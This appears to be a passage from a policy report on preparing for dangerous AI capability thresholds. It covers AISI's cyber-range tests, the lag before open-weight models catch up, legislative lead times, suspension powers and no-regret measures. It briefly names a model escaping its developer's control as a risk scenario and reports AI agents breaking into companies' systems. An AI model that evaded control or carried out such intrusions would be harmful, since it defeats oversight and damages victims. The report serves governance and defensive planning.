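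Comparing the two statements would be an easy check. The AI Office could also compare a company's tier dates with its hiring, its orders for computing power and the start dates of its safeguard projects. Scoring past forecasts is slower, but the results could matter under the Code, because companies must take account of uncertainties such as the historical accuracy of similar assessments when they decide how large a safety margin a model needs. If a company has consistently reached tiers earlier than it forecast, the AI Office can argue that its margins are too small.

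The AI Office needs staff who can question the assumptions behind a company's forecast. Otherwise, a company could satisfy the rule with a wide range of dates and a page of caveats. In 2025 the chairs warned that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for tracking frontier AI development and working out what it meant for enforcement. They recommended a technical foresight unit and a safety unit of 100 people. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser, but the role is for testing and evaluation.

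The differences between companies' tiers, already visible in their biology thresholds, are harder to fix. Because companies would be forecasting different events, an average of their forecasts would not predict when any one tier will be reached. GovAI finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare too, because methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Martino Lena (2026) complains more broadly that the AI Office is enforcing rules whose key terms the companies partly define for themselves. She proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible without dictating them.

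A taxonomy would only show which forecasts should not be combined. To get forecasts that can be combined, the AI Office could ask every company to forecast one common event for each risk, as well as its own next tier. In cyber, the event might be a model completing a fixed set of attacks on a protected network, in a test run by the AI Office or an institute it trusts. Leading models would eventually pass any such test, and the AI Office would have to replace it. Until then, the forecasts would be comparable, and the AI Office would not have to rely on the companies to say when the event had occurred.

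## How do testing institutes give governments and defenders notice?

The EU's AI Office collects developers' own forecasts, but government testing institutes can measure models directly. If they give every new model the same tests, they can estimate how fast a dangerous capability is growing and warn the agencies that advise defenders. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. It has sharply shortened its estimate of how long these capabilities take to double, and the newest models have improved faster than even the revised estimate predicted.

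### Turning test results into a rate

AISI gives models self-contained tasks, such as working out how an unfamiliar program operates or breaking into a website. It has timed human experts on more than a third of these tasks and uses expert estimates for the rest. It calculates each model's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate, then fits an exponential curve to the time horizons of the leading models of each period.

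In November 2025 this gave a doubling time of 8 months, which AISI had shortened to 4.7 months by February 2026. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May, reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded both trends. AISI could not tell whether their results were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend.

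The February estimate was fairly solid. It stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out, and METR's software tests implied 4.2 months. The newest models' time horizons are much less certain. Only six of AISI's tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI had no tasks hard enough to show where it would start to fail.

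AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare old and new models fairly, but attackers can use more. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that when the firm Lyptus Research raised a similar limit from two million tokens to ten million, the time horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex at a 50 percent success rate rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At the 5.7-month doubling time Lyptus measured, that increase equals about ten months of progress. If a planner sets a threshold in hours and uses a trend measured under a token limit to estimate when models will cross it, the estimate could be most of a year late, even if the doubling time is right.

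### What the first estimate would have got wrong

Suppose that in November 2025 a planner wanted a defence ready before models could reliably do cyber tasks that take an expert eight hours. AISI puts the time horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, from that autumn, at 16 minutes. Sonnet 4.5 was not the strongest cyber model of its time, so the planner might assume that the leading model could already do one-hour tasks. Eight hours would then be three doublings away.

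| Basis for the date | Crossing | Start, with a lead time of 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 8 months | November 2027 | November 2026 |
| Doubling every 4.7 months | January 2027 | January 2026 |
| Mythos Preview's results | By May 2026 | By May 2025 |

The February revision would have moved the planner's start ten months earlier, to a date that had just passed. A planner who knew the faster rate in November would still have been late, because the capability arrived well ahead of that trend too. AISI warns that its curve is not a prediction. To be ready in time, a planner would have had to take seriously the chance that the threshold would be crossed within months, which was sooner than either curve implied.

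### Testers have to forecast too

AISI's more realistic tests are *cyber ranges*, simulated networks that a model has to break into and take over. One range, The Last Ones, contains a 32-step attack route through a weakly defended company network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to do so. A later version of Mythos Preview solved a second range that no model had solved before, so an institute that tests each model only once may miss an important improvement.

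AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 1, 2026) reports that both models succeeded in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168.

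The result does not show that these models can break into any well-run company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats: no security team was watching the network, AISI had switched off one of Windows' main protections and the models' own safeguards, and a misconfigured router let the models skip the outermost defences. But AISI thinks that bigger budgets or a human steering the model could improve the results.

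Five months is longer than the doubling time AISI estimated in February. If an institute starts building its next test only when its hardest one becomes too easy, the leading models may more than double their time horizon before the new test is ready. The institute therefore has to design tests for models that don't exist yet, which requires a forecast. AISI had early access to leading models and still got this forecast wrong, so planners with less information should allow for larger errors.

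### Have the warnings changed decisions?

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* brought together two years of research on more than 30 systems. In its announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the government said it wanted to understand AI systems "as they evolve, not after the fact". AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister on AI, so the institute has a direct route to the top of government. But in its May account of the doubling times, AISI does not name any decision that the estimates changed. It says only that it tracks the rate to help governments prepare, and that it works with bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises organisations.

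In May 2025 the NCSC published its own assessment of AI's effect on the cyber threat up to 2027, which judged fully automated, advanced attacks unlikely before then. Zero Energy makes that judgement look less reliable, though it doesn't refute it, because nobody was defending the network. After the test, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told organisations to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date, and to fix vulnerabilities within hours instead of days.

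Here a test result changed what a government agency told the public. But organisations are free to ignore the advice, and Haigh admitted that only the urgency was new, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. The effect on ministers is harder to trace. The day before AISI published, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said AI had reached a "tipping point" and promised to put it at the top of the G20's agenda, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). He may have known the result, but the newspaper does not link his promise to it.

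The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests open-weight models and compares them with earlier closed ones. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model had cyber capabilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which had been released four months earlier. CAISI finished the assessment three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, so it could warn defenders but not affect the release.

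CAISI and AISI were quicker with Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which they tested before the release of its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found K3 significantly weaker than the newest leading models. A government may decide not to intervene because of a result like this, but such decisions rarely leave a public record.

Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders because of a forecast. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) explains that the pace of improvement led the company to expect other models to match Mythos Preview's ability to build complete cyberattacks. However, Anthropic made the forecast itself and had direct control over the release.

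### The second clock

The *adaptation buffer* is Helen Toner's term for the time between when a closed model first reaches a dangerous capability and when an open-weight model catches up. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argues that governments cannot keep a fixed level of capability out of circulation for long, because the cost of reproducing it falls quickly, and that they should use the buffer to make society harder to attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already made a similar case for reducing the harm a capability does once it has spread.

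Toner suggests that developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the spread of a capability, and forecasters by giving clear warning before it arrives. If defenders start acting on a forecast six months before a model crosses the threshold, and open-weight models catch up five months after, defenders have eleven months to prepare instead of five. In cyber, AISI's trend gave defenders no such extra time in 2026, because models reached the capability earlier than the trend implied.

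AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, estimates that the lag between frontier and open-weight models has shortened. Other groups report similar figures.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months on cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months on cyber |
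| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 4 months on cyber, 6 overall |
| Lyptus Research | Several models | 5.7 months on cyber |

Estimates for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, differ more. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Barry compares it with the closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that the US government estimates a lag of about four months, which would make GLM-5.3 roughly level with Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent.

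Anthropic has a commercial interest in criticising a cheaper rival with weaker safeguards, but the US estimate supports its view. Defenders should assume that the buffer for this capability has ended, because attackers can use the capability even if GLM-5.3 is weaker in other ways. The buffer lasted less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, to Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3's weights in late August.

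Some harm can begin before open-weight models reach the frontier. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe is more worried about criminals privately running a weaker model to help at every stage of an attack. This may also cost them very little. AISI estimated that a full attempt at one of its cyber ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

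### What can defenders finish in time?

The five-year figure for a national cyber defence system in the table below comes from a headline on ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*. The headline is about a project at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency that includes the NCSC. The other times are rough estimates for a large organisation.

| Defence | Likely lead time | Can it be ready in 4 to 7 months? |
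|---|---|---|
| Install an available patch on a well-maintained system | Hours to days | Yes |
| Remove unnecessary internet access, protect administrators' accounts and test backups | Weeks to months | Yes, if work starts immediately |
| Replace old systems that nobody can patch | A year or more | No, but staff can disconnect some of them |
| Build an AI-powered national cyber defence | Perhaps five years | No |

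With a five-month buffer, GCHQ would have to start its project four years and seven months before the threshold is crossed. The buffer is therefore useful mainly for work that organisations already know how to do. Slower work has to begin on the basis of a forecast.

Defenders also lose part of the buffer if they wait for official advice. Haigh expected open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, citing AISI's estimate that they lag by four to six months. Astra was released in early September, so a lag of that length would end between early January and early March. An organisation that waited for Haigh's advice on December 1 would have one to three months left, and one that took "during 2027" to mean the end of the year would probably be late.

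### Giving defenders a head start

Developers can make better use of the buffer by letting defenders search for flaws with a powerful model before attackers have one like it. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, which it announced with Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues report that participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Attackers can still exploit a flaw until someone has written a patch and users have installed it.

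Figures from Z.ai give some idea of how far repairs can fall behind discovery. The company says it worked with Chinese security teams to find 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. When it announced GLM-5.3, it had publicly disclosed 53 of them, about 2 percent, according to My Big Plunge's *China's Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows*. The company was keeping the rest secret while it notified the affected projects. It planned to release the model's weights about two weeks after the announcement, which left little time for repairs.

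In OpenAI's Daybreak programme, the first Red customers received GPT-6 Cyber about two months after Astra's release. If open-weight models take four to six months to catch up, those customers have a head start of only two to four months. OpenAI's count of 948 Linux flaws measures working attacks, so it doesn't show how much safer Linux users have become.

### Who gets access, and who installs the patches?

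Critics say these programmes admit too few people. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that restricted models are often expensive and hard to get, and that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without them. The security firm Aisle claims that its own system beats Mythos in several tests, though it has a commercial interest in saying so. If the critics are right, attackers can also find many of these bugs without Mythos, so excluding defenders gains less time than Anthropic hoped.

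Narrow access works reasonably well for widely used software. If a few specialists find a flaw in a browser and its maker fixes it, every user who installs the update benefits. Narrow access is much less helpful to a hospital with its own booking system, because nobody in the programme is likely to examine that system. Developers could admit more of these organisations through security firms they have already vetted.

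Slow patching is a more serious problem. Attackers can compare a program before and after an update to find the flaw it fixed, and AI makes this faster. If an attacker needs two days to do this and a company takes 60 days to install updates, the company is exposed for 58 days to an attack that might not have existed without the patch. Early access may therefore leave slow organisations worse off for a while. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) predicted more attacks on known but unpatched flaws.

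A commentary in Lawfare argues that governments should put less effort into restricting models and more into securing systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle". That is probably right over several years, but Anthropic's restrictions helped give defenders a few months with Mythos Preview before an open-weight rival appeared. The value of those months depends on how many patches reached users, so developers and governments should count patches installed as well as flaws found.

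## How can laws and policies be ready before a threshold is crossed?

A law can require every developer to build safeguards, including unwilling ones. But recent AI laws have taken, or will take, from one year to more than six years to go from first proposal to the date their requirements apply.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted or signed | Duties apply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 | June 2024 | December 2027, moved from August 2026 | 79 months |
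| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | June 2024 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | 51 months, or 63 to enforcement |
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed, September 2024 | Never | None |
| California SB 53 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York RAISE Act | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| Illinois SB 315 | By June 2026 | July 2026 | January 2027 and January 2028 | At least 6 and 18 months |

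SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down. After the veto, its sponsor introduced SB 53, a narrower bill based mainly on disclosure. SB 53 took only a year, but legislators had already debated most of the issues. Counted from SB 1047, the process took California nearly 23 months, about as long as New York's.

Illinois went further than either state by requiring annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, reports that lawmakers moved the bill's effective date from 2027 to 2028. In the final version, whistleblower protection and disclosures to the state start in January 2027, and safety frameworks and audits start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

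A measure that doubles every four months grows 64-fold in 24 months, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 11-fold. Growth this fast can make a threshold obsolete, although a 64-fold increase doesn't make models 64 times as dangerous. Suppose the best model can do one-hour cyber tasks when legislators propose stronger duties for any model that can do eight-hour ones. If task length doubles every four months, models will reach the threshold in 12 months, a year before a law that takes 24 months is ready.

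The EU's 63 months are long enough for nine doublings, or 512-fold growth, even at the slower rate. The 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models, but the slow process at least gave legislators time to notice that such models had become important and to add rules during the negotiations.

### Why the EU moved its own deadline

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that companies were supposed to have technical standards and guidelines before the duties began, and these weren't ready. The new dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as software that assesses job applicants, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

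The postponement took eight months to pass and came into force on July 27, 2026, six days before the old deadline. The law firm Garrigues called this the very last minute. Until then, companies had to prepare for a deadline that would probably be postponed. In May, a compliance vendor's guide, *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus (Proposal November 2025)* (2026), still advised customers not to rely on the postponement.

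The delayed duties mostly concern uses such as hiring and credit, and the duties for general-purpose models kept their dates, so the delay did not directly weaken protection against dangerous capabilities. But a capability law could be delayed in the same way. When legislators put a date in a law, they are forecasting when other people will finish the standards, tests and guidance it relies on, and the EU's forecast was at least 16 months too early.

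The same regulation banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, or material depicting child sexual abuse. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, the bans apply from December 2, 2026, just over four months after publication. A ban on a clearly described product can start quickly, probably because companies need no new technical standard to obey it.

### Changing a rule without a new law

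Legislators can pass the part of a law that takes longest early and let another body update the part most likely to become outdated. The AI Act lets the Commission change its computing threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations through a *delegated act*, a rule adopted under powers in an existing law. The European Parliament and the member states then have three months to object, or six if they extend the period. Preparing the delegated act takes extra time, but the process is still much quicker than passing a new law.

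SB 1047 would have let a Californian agency reset its computing threshold from 2027. SB 53 only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend new definitions each year, so the legislature must pass another law to adopt them. A scheduled review puts the subject on the agenda without anyone campaigning for it. But it may achieve little if nobody has agreed what evidence would justify changing the rule, as happened with Britain's Ten Year Rule.

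A law can also set duties that apply only once a model reaches a stated level. The European Commission can classify a model as posing systemic risk because of its capabilities, even if the model falls below the computing threshold. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the computing threshold, so this duty can start before the model is finished.

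A *sunset clause* ends a rule on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. It may shorten debate by winning over people who would reject an untested rule if it were permanent. Emergency powers are the fastest option. Under Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make temporary regulations when a serious emergency is happening or about to happen. The regulations lapse after seven days if Parliament doesn't approve them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

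All of these need people who can use them. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) questioned 29 European policymakers, researchers and other experts, who broadly agreed that whether AI rules last will depend more on enforcement than on technical wording. Very few of them worked in industry, and companies might care more about the wording. But an agency with the power to change a threshold can't do it well if nobody on its staff follows what models can do.

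### What a shelf-ready policy needs

A *shelf-ready policy* is a law, rule or plan that officials draft in advance and hold until a stated trigger occurs or a political opportunity arises. Before Covid-19, the British government had drafted a bill for an influenza pandemic. In March 2020 ministers adapted the draft, and Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act six days after they introduced it. Britain was still short of tests and protective equipment, which drafting a bill in advance could not provide.

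Besides its legal text, a policy prepared before a threshold is crossed needs rules for who may declare the trigger and on what evidence. It also needs money and staff already in place. A draft bill that Anthropic showed to members of Congress in 2026 answers some of these questions. *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the bill follows a June framework in which the company asked for government power to block risky models.

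CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* gives the bill's terms, citing Politico. Independent evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would periodically examine the developers and their most capable models. If the evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

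The judge would need evidence of a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control.

This chain of decisions is clear and doesn't involve the developer. Its weak point is the word "imminent". OpenAI's tests of Astra showed that the model could break into well-defended systems, but not that a billion-dollar attack was about to happen. A judge might reasonably refuse to act on such tests, and by the time somebody was planning an attack, a suspension might come too late. The 72 hours also start only after an assessment ends, which can take months.

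The reported draft also leaves out automated AI research. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had listed it among four risks that should allow the government to block a model. Less than four weeks after the draft became public, Anthropic announced that it had met its own threshold for automated research. According to CNA, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill.

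Finding qualified evaluators may take longer than passing the law. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that in October the company began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people. Six developers with teams of that size would need 36 specialists who hold no shares in the companies and understand their newest models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that it and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to spend at least $1 billion over five years to build this capacity. It adds that there are no standards yet for what such evaluators should see or how they should report. A sponsor of the Illinois bill was more confident, telling Rewind 93.5 that small specialist firms and large accounting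 firms could already do the audits.

Governments can look for gaps before an emergency by rehearsing one. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues compared the US government's powers with three imagined emergencies: a model escaping control, a foreign state stealing a model's weights, and users bypassing a model's safeguards to develop a biological weapon. Each calls for a different first step. A court order to suspend a model would help in the third case if the model still ran on its developer's servers, but it would not stop anyone from using a stolen copy. A government therefore needs several plans prepared in advance and an official responsible for noticing when one is out of date.

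### How the Red Cross acts on a forecast

The International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies has addressed a similar problem for floods and storms. Aid agencies used to raise most of their money after a disaster. Under *forecast-based action*, a national society writes a protocol for one hazard, stating which forecast will trigger action, what staff will do in the days before the disaster, and what this will cost. The Federation approves the protocol in advance and releases the money when the forecast reaches the trigger, so nobody has to launch an appeal or argue about whether the forecast is serious enough.

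In July 2017 the Bangladesh Red Crescent used this method to give about 1,000 poor households around $60 each before a flood peaked. Researchers later found that these households had better access to food and took on less high-interest debt than similar households that had received nothing. The households were not randomly assigned to receive the money, so some of the difference may have had other causes.

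The agencies accept in advance that they will sometimes act when no flood comes. If a measure costs $60 and prevents a loss of $200, it is worth taking whenever the chance of a flood is above 30 percent. An agency that acts at 30 percent will, on average, act unnecessarily seven times out of ten and still break even. People who have agreed to this beforehand are less likely to abolish the scheme after the first false alarm.

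Some protocols have two triggers. A forecast made a week or more ahead starts cheap preparations, such as moving supplies and checking lists of recipients, and a later, more certain forecast releases the main aid. An AI law could work the same way. If a model solved half of a reserved set of attack tasks, the law could release money for more evaluators, require the developer to report every month, and have time booked with a judge. The government could suspend a model only on stronger evidence. The first step costs little and is easy to reverse, so it can rest on weaker evidence than a finding of "imminent" harm would require.

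Rivers flood often enough for the Red Cross to check how a trigger would have performed over past decades. AI planners can't do this for the first model to cross a threshold, so legislators should expect to set the first triggers badly and should give somebody the power to correct them.

### Anthropic's proposals on evaluators and pace

In October 2026 Anthropic promised two further policy documents. The first, due on December 15, will propose how governments can support independent evaluators inside AI companies, including who pays them, what they can see and how they stay independent. The second, due on January 15, 2027, will either make a proposal on the pace of AI development or explain why there is none. Anthropic's existing proposals would block dangerous models, but the company now thinks that speed itself could become a risk if AI automates AI research.

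Anthropic's roadmap still listed both goals as open on November 24. On November 30, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) covered both subjects in what Amodei called "an early outline" of legislation, so the outline probably doesn't replace either document. He wants evaluators to have employee-like access at every leading developer. He also wants to limit the speed of AI development, as detailed in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. A developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to build its successors, except for safety work, and an agency could extend the wait. The agency would also set capability levels above which a developer could not train or release a model without matching improvements in safety. Amodei proposed no values for these levels.

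The waiting period could start without anyone forecasting when the threshold will be crossed. If a developer finishes a leading model every 120 days, a 60-day wait leaves each new model 60 days to help build the next, and a 90-day wait leaves 30. Older models could still help during the wait.

Anthropic is trying a wait of 14 days, which leaves 106 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly short. He assumes for the sake of argument that runaway improvement would take six more generations of models, and six 14-day waits add up to only 12 weeks. He is right that the waits would add little time, but Anthropic calls its wait an experiment. The trial may still show whether outsiders can check that a company keeps to the rule, which lawmakers would need to know.

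thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the outline but doubts that it would have much force. A company can fill a mandatory risk report with harmless material, and he notes that Anthropic already writes one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. On access, CNA reports that METR's team cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, though METR may object to them publicly. A law that depends on evaluators should therefore state what they may see before anyone needs their answer.

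Congress may soon have a chance to pass such a law. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI wanted testing, incident reporting and evaluations before release, but Congress didn't pass a law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. That is enough to pass many bills, but President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. According to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Democrats could push a bill through "over the next few years". If a bill passed in mid-2027 and gave companies a year to comply, its duties would start in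 mid-2028.

### Which measures are worth taking whatever happens?

Some measures don't need a trigger because they are worth their cost whether a model crosses the threshold early, late or never. These are called *no-regret measures*. A planner can test a measure by comparing its net benefit in each case with that of the next best use of the same money and staff. The measure fails if its net benefit is lower in any of the three cases.

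The table applies the test to the next dangerous threshold, whatever that is. A score of 2 means clearly worth it, 1 probably worth it, 0 about even, and −1 probably not worth it. The scores are rough judgements, and readers who disagree with one can see which results would change.

| Measure | Crossed early | Crossed late | Never crossed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 2 | 1 | Passes |
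| Whistleblower protection | 2 | 1 | 1 | Passes |
| A small permanent evaluation team | 2 | 1 | 0 | Just passes |
| Patching, backups and other basic cyber defence | 2 | 2 | 2 | Passes |
| Model security against criminals and insiders (SL3) | 2 | 2 | 1 | Passes |
| Model security against the most capable states (SL5) | 1 | 2 | −1 | Fails |

Incident reporting would have been useful in 2026 even if AI had advanced no further, because AI agents were already breaking into other companies' systems. It is more useful if a threshold is crossed late, because regulators would have years of reports to learn from. Whistleblower protection takes few resources and matters most when a company has a reason to hide a result, as it may when its model crosses a threshold before safeguards are ready.

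Of the measures that pass, the evaluation team scores lowest, and a much larger team would fail. If no model ever crosses the threshold, the team can still show governments which models they can safely leave alone, but it needs scarce specialists who could be doing other work. Tests of models go out of date within months, so a government should spend the money on people who can write new ones.

Basic cyber defence is clearly worth having even if the threshold is never crossed, because it also stops ordinary criminals. SL5 security takes so long to build that work started today would probably not be finished before an early crossing, though it would protect later models. If the threshold were never crossed, companies would have spent tens of billions of dollars on data centres they didn't need.

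A survey of 76 experts supports the benefit side of some of these scores. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked them whether each of 27 measures would effectively reduce four kinds of risk. Depending on the risk, 70 to 91 percent agreed for incident reporting, 62 to 87 percent for independent audits before release, and 66 to 75 percent for whistleblower protection. Limits that would halt development or release, set by a third party, got less support, at 51 to 78 percent. The survey assumed that the law would require each measure and that competent regulators would oversee it. It didn't cover whether the measures were worth their cost, and only about 8 percent of the experts worked in industry.

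### Choosing a plan without agreeing on the odds

A measure that fails the no-regret test may still be a good idea. SL5, for example, could prevent a very large loss. *Robust decision-making*, a method that Robert Lempert and colleagues developed at RAND, helps people compare such measures when they can't agree on probabilities. Analysts use a computer to test a proposed plan against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. They look for the conditions under which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and test it again. Decision-makers can then see what they would have to believe to prefer one plan to another.

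RAND researchers used the method on the long-term plan of a water agency in southern California. The plan did badly if rainfall declined, less rain soaked into the ground and climate change cut the supply from elsewhere. The agency could watch for those conditions and prepare more recycling and conservation in case they appeared, without having to predict the climate. The method behind London's flood plan, called adaptive pathways, is based on similar reasoning.

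In a simplified AI example, a government can wait until a threshold is crossed, put everything in place now, or prepare in stages by drafting the law, funding a small team and setting triggers for the rest. The table uses invented figures to compare the total cost of each choice, including harm.

| Plan | Crossed early | Crossed late | Never crossed | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 100 | 40 | 0 | 70 |
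| Prepare in stages | 45 | 15 | 5 | 15 |
| Build everything now | 30 | 25 | 30 | 30 |

A plan's *regret* in a given future is its cost minus the cost of the best plan for that future. If the threshold is crossed early, waiting costs 100 and building everything, the best plan, costs 30, so the regret of waiting is 70. The regret of preparing in stages is never more than 15, and it is 5 if the threshold is never crossed, because the preparation is then wasted.

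If the government sees a 20 percent chance that the threshold is never crossed, building everything is the better plan only if the chance of an early crossing is above 52 percent. Two ministers who put the chance of an early crossing at 20 and 50 percent can therefore support the same plan. This result depends on the cost estimates, and a government that left out the worst futures or underestimated their harm could be confident in the wrong plan.

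### Are any measures really free of regret?

Very few measures have no drawbacks. Incident reporting takes engineers away from other safety work and can reveal trade secrets. A regulator that receives too many trivial reports may miss the important one. Passing a transparency law takes political effort that its supporters could have put into something stronger. Amodei wrote in June that advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that kept options open, and that these were "not enough". A government could pass every measure that scores well in the table and still have no power to stop a dangerous model.

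The objection is right about the label, and "low-regret" would be more accurate. But it doesn't justify waiting, because waiting also uses up time that can't be recovered. It is better to use the test to decide what to do first, and then use triggers or robust decision-making for measures with large costs.

A more serious objection is that officials may misuse a power prepared in advance. An official who can stop a model can also use that power to punish a company for its politics or favour a rival. Emergency powers are also hard to end. For more than 45 years, US presidents kept renewing the national emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979. Sunset clauses don't always work either. Congress gave 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act an end date, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

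Failing to prepare a law in advance doesn't remove this danger. In June 2026, with no such law in place, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA. It had banned the company from the Pentagon in February. A law that lists the permitted reasons for a suspension, requires published evidence and sends the case to a judge could give a company more protection than it has now. Without such a law, officials in a crisis would have to stretch powers that legislators wrote for other purposes.

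The protections can also make the power too weak. Anthropic's draft allows only the Department of Commerce to ask for a suspension, which prevents other agencies from harassing a company. But if the department's head favours the industry, nobody else can act. The reported draft would also override some state laws, including California's, though states have produced enforceable duties faster than Congress. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further. A second route to the court, for example through a state attorney general, would make it harder for one official to block a justified request, and the judge could still reject an abusive one.

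## Can biodefences be ready before AI gives attackers significant help?

Some biodefences can be ready in time. From October 2027, scientists with US federal funding should be able to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders, but cleaning the air in most public buildings would probably take ten years. Whether these defences come soon enough depends on when AI starts to give attackers significant help, and the evidence on this is hard to reconcile.

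### Experts misjudged the date

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), 46 specialists in biology or biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that kills more than 100,000 people. The specialists' median estimate was 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments.

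They also estimated 1.25 percent for an AI that enabled half of all non-experts to make an influenza virus. This is oddly low, because such an AI would be far more dangerous than one that does well on a test. The estimates are probably too rough to support a claim more precise than "several times higher".

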